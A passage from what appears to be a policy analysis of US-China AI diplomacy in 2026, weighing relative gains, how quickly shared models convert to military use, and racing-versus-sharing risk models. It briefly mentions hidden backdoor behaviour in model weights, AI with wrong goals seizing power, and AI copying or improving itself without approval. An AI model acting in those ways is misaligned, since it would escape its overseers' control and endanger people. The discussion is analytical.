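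Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that talks with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property. This is a fear of cheating, which better safeguards might address. Senator James Lankford supported the talks because both countries faced threats from AI.

### The Washington summit in September

The May talks had produced no signed agreement by the time Xi was preparing to visit Washington (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). After that visit, which ended on 26 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents.

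The White House did not define what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other when one occurred. This matters for relative gains because a warning can give the other side some capability. If the United States reported that one of its models had found a flaw in common banking software, China could repair the flaw or exploit it. A bare notice that a system had malfunctioned would reveal much less. Each side can choose how much to include in its warnings, so the channel alone does not commit either to share anything useful for building AI.

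Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

On 26 September Trump gave the plainest statement of relative-gains reasoning by either leader. Asked about working with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

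Trump said he refused because the American lead was wide, whereas Lieshout expected a state with a wide lead to worry less about its partner's gains. Trump's remark is closer to Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader that is far enough ahead keeps its discoveries because it has little fear of losing the race.

Three days later he gave a different reason, saying he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. A president could hold that view without minding China's gains. The two reasons are compatible, since the American lead comes from American companies, but his statements alone don't show which mattered more to him.

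### October and the Shenzhen meeting

On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump was still dismissing such calls despite the progress at the summit, and that he had announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. He was thus willing to have companies address the dangers of AI at home, but not to work with China on them.

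He met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards he told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The leaders did not resolve their disputes over chips and rare earths.

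The next day, Bessent reported a more definite result, saying both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work in practice. If both kept the promise, they would accept similar limits without learning how each other's models work. The harder problem would be detecting cheating, since an outsider can hardly tell whether an officer or a program chose a target.

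None of the agreements announced in 2026 commits either country to give the other a model, a training method or a chip. A theory of relative gains would predict roughly this, because warnings and shared rules need not change who is ahead. But two governments that wanted a friendly summit without giving up much would be expected to do the same, so the agreements are weak evidence about motives. The chip rules are better evidence. Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead in the same interview in which he described the understanding on military AI.

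## Whether shared AI can be turned into military advantage

China's larger gain from a deal would trouble Washington much less if China could use it only in hospitals and factories. Washington's concern therefore depends partly on convertibility, which is how readily a state can turn a shared capability into military advantage. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, suppose the leader's gain of 3 adds nothing to its armed forces. If less than about 43 per cent of the laggard's gain of 8 becomes military power, the laggard has no reason to attack, even if war costs it nothing.

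### From a model to a military effect

An army that receives a model needs computers to run it, data to feed it, and integration with the army's weapons and command systems. It also needs trained staff and a doctrine (an agreed way of fighting) that uses the model's answers. Suppose an army achieves 90 per cent of what is possible in computing, 80 per cent in data, 50 per cent in integration, 80 per cent in training and 70 per cent in doctrine. If these percentages multiply, the army gains only 20 per cent of the model's potential, or 1.6 of the laggard's 8 units. If it achieved 90 per cent in all five, it would gain 59 per cent, or 4.7 units.

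Computing power seldom limits small projects. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a laboratory of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) that asked in May 2025 for just sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Running a model on a drone is harder. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites Chinese military researchers who considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones. A smaller model suited the drones better, but it reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

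A shared model also comes without military data. Maven Smart System, the American armed forces' main targeting software, drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research centre CSIS. Drew Cukor, who founded the project behind Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. China has its own satellites, radars and drones to supply a model with data, so a shared model would add more to its military power than to that of a country with few sensors.

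Integration can delay even a military that uses its own country's models. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in early July 2026 (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing and only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Integration with classified networks takes more effort. The PLA would have a further problem with an American model, because nobody can reliably rule out hidden behaviour in a model's weights. Chinese officials already worried about backdoors in Nvidia's chips.

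Training can produce many users without much military effect. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), but in one account the use that officials boasted about was paperwork (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

Doctrine may be the slowest step, because it requires commanders to change how they fight. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its plan for connecting sensors and commanders across all its forces, and that it was not sharing lessons from experiments well. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) says the PLA hopes AI will compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. That could make AI especially valuable to China, but officers with poor judgement may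 also fail to notice when the software is wrong.

### Military use in the United States

The United States has already taken a general-purpose language model through all these steps. It used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, that is ten times what was possible before Maven. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

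The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, so building the system took most of a decade. Adding a language model was much quicker. Palantir, the software company that builds Maven, announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and American forces were using Claude in a major war about fifteen months later.

The clearest measure of the benefit comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when an army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An unnamed official also said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold speedup from software that recognises objects in images. That estimate is harder to rely on because nobody has published how the official reached it.

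Striking more targets does not guarantee victory, and it leaves less time to check each one. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) notes that on the first day of the war a bomb hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. American officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Whatever part AI played in that strike, a military that uses AI to move faster can also act on bad information sooner.

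### Military use in China

The evidence on China consists mainly of what its armed forces have tried to buy. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the requests they analysed had small budgets, and many gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA wanted prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell which projects had worked.

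DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, and FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) describes the PLA using it in a range of support roles by March. That month, a PLA unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for computer attack and defence, that could work with DeepSeek on "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

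How far these projects have got is much less clear. Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind the Jamestown Foundation's research (Taipei Times, 2025). In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published further purchasing records but did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek (IANS, *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills*, 2026). China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat record to compare with the American one. The tenders are good evidence that the PLA would try to use a shared model within weeks, but weak evidence that it would succeed.

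### The case for slow conversion

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that copying advanced weapons has become much harder since the late nineteenth century. Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite having far more access to foreign technology through trade, investment and spying. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that China had invested more than $20 billion in jet engines in a decade, yet its most advanced engine still exploded in ground tests. Much of the necessary knowledge is spread among thousands of experienced people, and an error as small as an impurity in a turbine blade can ruin a weapon.

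China has since built stealth fighters in large numbers and fitted them with Chinese engines, so complexity seems to have delayed it rather than stopped it. The argument also applies less well to a model than to a jet engine. Someone who steals a blueprint still has to make the engine, but model weights are the finished product and work as well for the recipient as for the developer. The Gillis' point about integration does carry over to AI. They observed that a perfect component may fail next to parts it was not designed for, and an American model could fail in the same way on a Chinese command network.

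The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so few navies have mastered them. Running a shared model is cheap by comparison, so the main obstacle is reorganisation. An army whose branches refuse to pool their data may gain little even from an excellent model.

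An opponent can also reduce the military advantage that AI provides. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state facing better AI could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect important systems from networks. Such measures could make a model that is good at finding missile launchers bad at it within a year.

Jeffrey Ding, who studies technology and national power, thinks countries gain power more by spreading a technology through their economies than by inventing it. GZERO Media's *Winning the AI race isn't about who invented it first* reports that Ding draws this lesson from steam and electricity. In 2023 Ding and Allan Dafoe argued that electricity affected armed forces broadly but late, and that its effects favoured countries with strong electrical industries.

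If Ding is right, sharing AI with China's hospitals and factories would do little for the PLA next year but could add a lot to Chinese power in twenty years. A leading state that expects the rivalry to last that long cannot treat civilian gains as harmless.

### The case for fast conversion

One general-purpose model can do many military jobs. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a single DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Once such a model runs on one secure network, the military can copy it to others for little more than the cost of the computers.

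Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect AI to let armies convert some civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months, because the changes are mostly to software and data. They cite the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where fighters quickly armed commercial drones. A timescale of hours is plausible for modifying a drone that already flies, but much less so for adding AI to a classified network, given how long the Pentagon took to add ChatGPT to an unclassified one.

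That delay may shrink as models do more of the integration themselves. Maven already includes a tool that lets users build language-model functions without writing code. The PLA has explored using several Chinese models on isolated networks for software development and AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Models that can write and test the links between military systems would remove much of the difficulty the Gillis describe, at least in software. With hardware, a model could suggest a better alloy for a turbine blade, but somebody would still have to cast the blade and run the engine.

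An army can also prepare for a better model by first connecting its own state's model to its command systems. Suppose a state is six months behind the leader in AI and its army needs a year to make those connections. If the army starts today, the state will have matched the leader's present model before the work is finished, so receiving that model now would not help the army. If the connections already exist, the army gets six months' use of a better model than its own state could build. The PLA's experiments with DeepSeek therefore make an American transfer more useful to it now than in 2024.

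This assumes that an army can easily replace one model with another. Palantir says its software works with many models. But when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over limits on military use, Olson reported that removing Claude would take months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not easily start using other models because connecting them to classified systems took so much work.

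### Which capabilities convert fastest

The times below are rough judgements for a country like China, which already has capable armed forces and its own AI developers.

| Capability | What an army needs besides the model | Likely time to military use |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Access to target networks and somewhere to practise | Weeks to months |
| Intelligence analysis | Its own sensors and a secure network | Months |
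| Logistics | Accurate records of supplies, vehicles and routes | Months to a few years |
| Weapons design | Test ranges, materials and factories | Years |
| Medicine and education | Very little, but the military benefit is indirect | Years, if at all |

Shared AI can be turned to military use fastest in cyber operations, because the model produces software, which an attacker can use without manufacturing anything. The advantage can also disappear quickly, since a defender who finds the flaw an attack relies on can repair it. Intelligence analysis is nearly as fast because translating and summarising are the same tasks in an embassy, a company or an army. Logistics software is also similar in civilian and military use, but its recommendations will be poor if a depot's records are wrong.

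AI can speed up designing weapons more than building them. The Jamestown Foundation reports that a senior engineer who worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters has said his team uses DeepSeek. The team still has to build and fly each aircraft it designs.

Medicine and education help an army mainly by keeping soldiers healthy and teaching them skills. AI for discovering drugs is an important exception. Vaynman and Volpe warn that it could help a laboratory to engineer dangerous pathogens without any outward sign of military work.

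### AI that speeds up AI research

Even a coding assistant with no direct military use could help the lagging state's developers build a model that can break into networks or plan air strikes. Keeping the assistant from the army would not prevent this, because the army could wait for the model those developers build with it.

Suppose the laggard is six months behind and spends half its research time writing code and analysing results, and the other half waiting for computers to run experiments. If a shared model doubles the speed of the coding and analysis, the laggard can do a year's work in nine months. It then gains four months on the leader every year and draws level after eighteen months, provided the leader's pace stays the same. Even if coding and analysis took no time at all, the laggard's pace would only double, because the experiments would take as long as before. A shortage of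 chips therefore limits this kind of gain but does not remove it.

A leader that shares a model would normally be using it to speed up its own research too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that a small initial lead in AI development could compound into a much larger one, and sharing the model would give up this chance to pull further ahead. The paper also stresses that many of the military benefits people expect from such a lead, such as "wonder weapons", are speculative. Even so, a leader has more reason to withhold a good research assistant than a tool for sorting satellite images, even though only the satellite tool looks military.

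### What a leader could share without strengthening an army

A promise to supply only civilian organisations would give the United States little protection. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, studied 338 suppliers of AI-related products to the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, and many advertised products with both civilian and military uses.

Chip sales have the same weakness. McFaul and Bresnick argue that American chips help the PLA even when only civilian companies buy them, because the PLA adopts the models those companies train. Jensen Huang has said that the PLA cannot rely on American chips, and many of its tenders do require Chinese technology, but it can still use Huawei chips to run models that companies trained on Nvidia's.

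A licence does little to stop military use once a model's weights are public. The Jamestown Foundation found that Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, had become a preferred base for Chinese military and security applications, although Meta's licence forbade military use.

AI is easier to keep out of a rival's weapons when the model stays on the leading state's own computers. The PLA would be unwise to send target data to American servers or to depend in wartime on a service that Washington could switch off. But it can still use the model's answers to train its own systems. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had done this with answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI,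 Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) explains that the resulting models are small enough to run locally. Papers and patents are evidence of research, not of working weapons. However, the researchers obtained these answers even though both companies restrict access in China, and an agreement that opened access would make such answers easier to obtain.

Specialised tools look safest to share. A model that only reads chest scans contains little else for an army to extract, and the leader could probably accept its use in military hospitals. A teaching assistant is riskier if it is a general model with special instructions, because anyone who receives the weights can change the instructions.

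Governments could also deliberately keep civilian and military AI apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies agree to put identifying marks in military AI or run it on separate hardware. They point out that long-range missiles and space rockets looked alike in the early 1960s but were easy to tell apart by the 1970s, after governments put missiles in underground silos and kept launching space rockets from above ground. However, satellites can detect a silo but not a mark in a file. An army could hide its use of a shared model by leaving out the mark, and inspectors would need access to its most secret networks to find out. The proposal would work better for states that want to prove their compliance than against a state that intends to cheat.

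A tool for reading scans could stay separate from military use for many years. If the leader shared access to a general model without its weights, the model's most advanced abilities might stay out of the PLA's hands for only a few months, until users had collected enough answers to train a partial substitute. The PLA could start work with shared weights as soon as it had a copy. Better models will shorten the software steps first, so the leader can expect the longest delays where an army needs new factories, flight tests or experienced crews.

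## Whether a shared risk of catastrophe outweighs the wish to stay ahead

A lead in AI is worth less if the race to keep it might destroy both countries. A model that escaped its developers' control, or a war over who would build advanced AI first, could harm the leading country as much as its rival. The leading country might then do better by sharing its AI, even if its rival gained more and could turn all of that gain into military power.

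Suppose the leader expects to get 70 per cent of the value of the future if the two states race and avoid disaster, and 60 per cent if it shares its AI and they avoid disaster, with the laggard getting the rest. Suppose also that sharing leaves a 5 per cent risk of a disaster in which both lose everything. Sharing is then worth 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 to the leader. If racing carries a risk p of the same disaster, it is worth 0.7(1 − p), so the leader does better by sharing when p is above about 19 per cent.

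To make up for the leader's smaller portion, sharing has to raise the chance of avoiding disaster by more than a sixth. If the risk from racing is below about 14 per cent, even removing it completely would not be enough. This threshold depends heavily on how much sharing reduces the leader's portion. If the portion fell only to 0.69, sharing would benefit the leader at any racing risk above about 6 per cent.

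The risk of catastrophe must be higher to persuade a leader that cares about its rival's gains to share. With a k of 1 in Grieco's formula, and before allowing for disaster, racing is worth 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 and sharing is worth 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The break-even risk rises to about 31 per cent, or about 53 per cent for a leader that cares only about the difference between the two portions. Such a leader regards mutual destruction as no worse than a tie, since neither state is ahead afterwards. Few governments can really think this way, so a large enough shared danger should outweigh almost any concern about relative gains.

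### Models of a dangerous race

The break-even calculation takes the risk from racing as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models where that risk comes from. In the model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster equals the safety level that team chose.

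A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. More enmity and more teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More information about capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

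When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level s depends on its lead Δ. The follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its safety as high as 0.6 without being overtaken, which leaves a 40 per cent risk of disaster.

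This complicates the case for sharing. If a transfer narrows the lead to 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, and the risk rises to 60 per cent. The transfer would also have to reduce enmity from 0.5 to about 0.33 just to bring the risk back to 40 per cent.

Enmity also affects the break-even point calculated earlier. If the leader's portion of 0.7 is really a 70 per cent chance of winning everything, the calculation assumes that defeat is as bad as extinction. If the leader thinks life after a Chinese victory would be worth 0.4, so that e is 0.6, sharing becomes the better choice once racing carries a risk above about 12 per cent. Much of the disagreement in Washington may therefore be about how bad losing would be, as well as how dangerous AI is.

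Stafford and Trager, who proposed the bargain over shared discoveries, also worked with Allan Dafoe on *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which is about risky technology races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) groups such work with other models in which competition gives states reasons to deploy risky systems or invest too little in safety. The same pressure could weaken the effect of sharing a safety method. If the method halves the risk of each experiment and both states then run twice as many, the total risk stays about the same.

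### Whether racing is still the better choice

People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present this view in a matrix, then argue against it. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The middle column below gives their payoffs, which they intend only as a ranking. The right-hand column treats the payoffs as real values and adds an invented risk of a disaster that leaves both states with 0. That risk is 30 per cent if one state races and 40 per cent if both do.

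| What the states do | Payoffs without a risk of disaster | Payoffs with the invented risks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.8 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1.2 each |

Without the risk of catastrophe, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. With the risk, a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because its payoff is 3 rather than the 2.8 it would get by racing. This is true only if one-sided racing carries at least a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the rival races, racing is still better than holding back, with a payoff of 1.2 rather than 0. A state should therefore hold back only if it is more than 86 per cent confident that its rival will do the same. The shared risk gives both states a reason to cooperate, but they still need some way to check on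 each other.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the others completely. If a state that holds back gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0 when no disaster occurs, the confidence it needs falls to about 71 per cent. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but think this certainty is implausible, partly because a state's own behaviour affects its rival's.

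They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power, or people could use obedient systems to seize it. A state could start a war to stop a rival from building AGI first. Repeated disruption could lead to social collapse, or people could gradually hand over so much control that they could not get it back. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who doubts one may still have to take the others seriously. Five independent risks of slightly over 4 per cent each would together reach the 19 per cent break-even. Sharing would reduce some of these risks more than others. It might make a preventive war less likely but give another government the means to misuse AI.

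In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a less hopeful model, a game in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth but the United States and China both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike, and each makes the competition worse. Institutionalists usually expect repeated play to help.

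Root's model produces conditions for cooperation only when it includes existential and other large risks that accumulate over time. Even a modest risk can become important this way, since a 3 per cent annual risk comes to about 19 per cent over seven years. But the cooperation in the model supports non-proliferation, or keeping a technology from spreading. Two governments that fear a catastrophe might agree to restrict other countries' access to the technology without sharing anything with each other.

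### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han studied such a race in an experiment where 338 people played companies, each developing a technology in competition with one other player. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately. It earned 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied shared it.

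Each Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback, which wiped out the earnings of a player who had won or tied. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a setback, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10 per cent group, but only 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group.

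Players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held. Unsafe choices did not differ significantly between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict what they chose.

The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, so it is less secure. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice, with the odds of choosing Unsafe nearly twice as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The estimates show no such reduction for players who had just chosen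 Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

The setback also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster with AI could hit both states. When the danger is shared, a state's own caution protects it less because its rival can still ruin it. The state also has more to gain from an agreement that both will be careful. The experiment did not test whether people would make such an agreement.

If laggards take the most risks, a leader could make the race safer by helping its rival keep up. Stafford and Trager's sharing bargain works partly this way, because the laggard stops its own research. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a narrower lead makes the leader less careful. Whether sharing reduces the danger therefore depends on which state is more likely to cause an accident and what the laggard gives up in return.

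### Nuclear weapon locks

In the early 1960s the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union, which made both countries safer without narrowing the American lead. American engineers had developed these locks to stop anyone, including an officer who seized a nuclear weapon, from detonating it without the code.

According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Washington gave Moscow the basic designs of its early nuclear weapon locks because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation. The locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

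A lock does not increase a warhead's power or a missile's range, and understanding the principle does not reveal the other side's codes. The Soviet Union could use the idea only to control its own weapons better. This also benefited the United States, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In the break-even calculation, the American portion stayed at 0.7, so any reduction in risk was worth having. A lock might make a government more willing to spread its weapons among many units, which could bring a small military benefit, but this would hardly have changed the balance between two states that could already devastate each other.

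Few AI safety methods are easy to separate from capability. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, a common method, can make harmful answers rarer, but it also makes the model better at doing what users want, including military users. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies research on verification and shared protocols as better suited to cooperation. It also suggests that a state could share a technique that reliably stopped AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided the technique revealed nothing sensitive.

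In the 1960s the United States had a working lock for nuclear weapons that it could describe to the Soviet Union, but it has no equivalent for the most dangerous AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) reliably act as its developers intend. For now, American laboratories could share partial methods and warnings about failures, but these would probably reduce the risk less than a finished solution would.

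### When sharing leaves the danger in place

Suppose racing carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, well above the break-even. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525 to the leader, so sharing is better only if it brings the risk below 12.5 per cent. If the laggard is as worried as the leader, it may slow down and use the leader's safety methods, cutting the risk to 5 per cent. If it thinks the danger is exaggerated, it may use what the leader shares to race harder, leaving the risk at 25 per cent or higher. On these figures, the leader should share only if it is more than 62.5 per cent confident that the laggard will slow down.

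Sharing can also create new dangers. If two governments hold a model's weights, thieves have two places to steal them from, and two sets of officials can misuse them. If this adds 8 percentage points to the 5 per cent risk that remains after sharing, the risk from racing must exceed about 25 per cent, rather than 19, before the leader does better by sharing. A leader can avoid most of the added risk by sharing safety tests or warnings instead of weights, much as the United States shared the design of a lock for nuclear weapons but not the design of the weapons.

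Some supporters of a strong American lead think the lead itself provides safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. A developer that is six months ahead can spend those months testing its system before anyone overtakes it. Suppose releasing a system immediately carries a 30 per cent risk of disaster, and each month of safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Six months of work would reduce the risk to about 8 per cent, but three months would reduce it only to about 15 per cent. A transfer that shortened the lead from six months to three would therefore nearly double the risk, unless it made the rival's work much safer.

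This is a good objection to sharing capability, but it applies only to a leader that is willing to use up its lead. The laggard can catch up during every month of testing, so a government that refuses to let the gap shrink will never take the time to test that is supposed to make the lead valuable for safety. Six months of testing by the leader would also do nothing to prevent an accident in the laggard's laboratories.

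### How Washington sees the danger

In early September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by racing towards AI that improves itself. Smith (2026) recounts in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Hubinger agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans at about 50 per cent.

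These figures estimate the total danger, but the leader's choice depends on how much of it sharing would remove. Comparing them with the 19 per cent break-even therefore does not show that Irving should favour sharing while Hubinger might not. Even if racing carried a 50 per cent risk, sharing would have to bring it below about 42 per cent to be worthwhile for the leader. A pessimist who thinks disaster is likely whatever governments do has little reason to give up part of the American lead.

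Someone can also call for a slowdown without calling for sharing. Amodei, for example, would keep the chip restrictions on China. If both countries slowed down equally, they could reduce the danger without changing who was ahead, which a worried leader would accept more easily than a transfer. The laboratories' leaders may also have commercial reasons to prefer a slowdown that binds their competitors. But their companies would lose some sales by waiting, so their warnings are better evidence of concern than warnings that put no sales at risk.

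President Trump publicly rejected the warnings. The day after Amodei's call, he blamed them on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He also argued that winning would help address the risks. At the United Nations on 22 September, he promised to encourage the technology and not rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Four days later, he compared the fears with global warming, which he has called a hoax (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*).

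Trump has given two reasons to keep racing. The first is that the dangers won't happen, in which case racing carries almost no risk and sharing gains the leader nothing. The second is that winning makes AI safer, in which case the leader should protect its lead even when the risk is high. Evidence that AI is dangerous would weaken only the first reason. To change his mind, someone would also have to persuade him that an American victory could itself end in disaster.

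Trump's tone had softened by 20 November, when he said that he and Xi Jinping would "do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) also quotes him as saying of the technology, "It may be too super." This suggests he accepts that there is some danger, but he would have to be much more convinced of it to share the technology than to agree to guardrails that preserve the American lead.

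### How Beijing sees the danger

Chinese state publications have taken the risk of losing control of AI more seriously than Trump has in public. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in its headline, warned that even small differences between an advanced AI's goals and human values could become dangerous. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the Chinese government's AI safety framework warns that AI may start to accelerate its own development. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe.

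The strongest warning came in mid-November from *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal. It described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and warned that the resulting AI could develop goals contrary to what people expect and threaten human survival. According to the post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

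Earlier articles from the same publisher show how Chinese officials can accept the danger and still want to move quickly. In May, Yu (2026), the head of a government research institute, repeated Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. Yu's article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, discusses AI's frontier and the competition over it. In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), which asks who will take the blame if AI gets out of control, cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a complete loss of control. Zhong concluded that more and more people see this as a real risk, but firmly rejected giving up AI development and argued for developing AI while governing it better.

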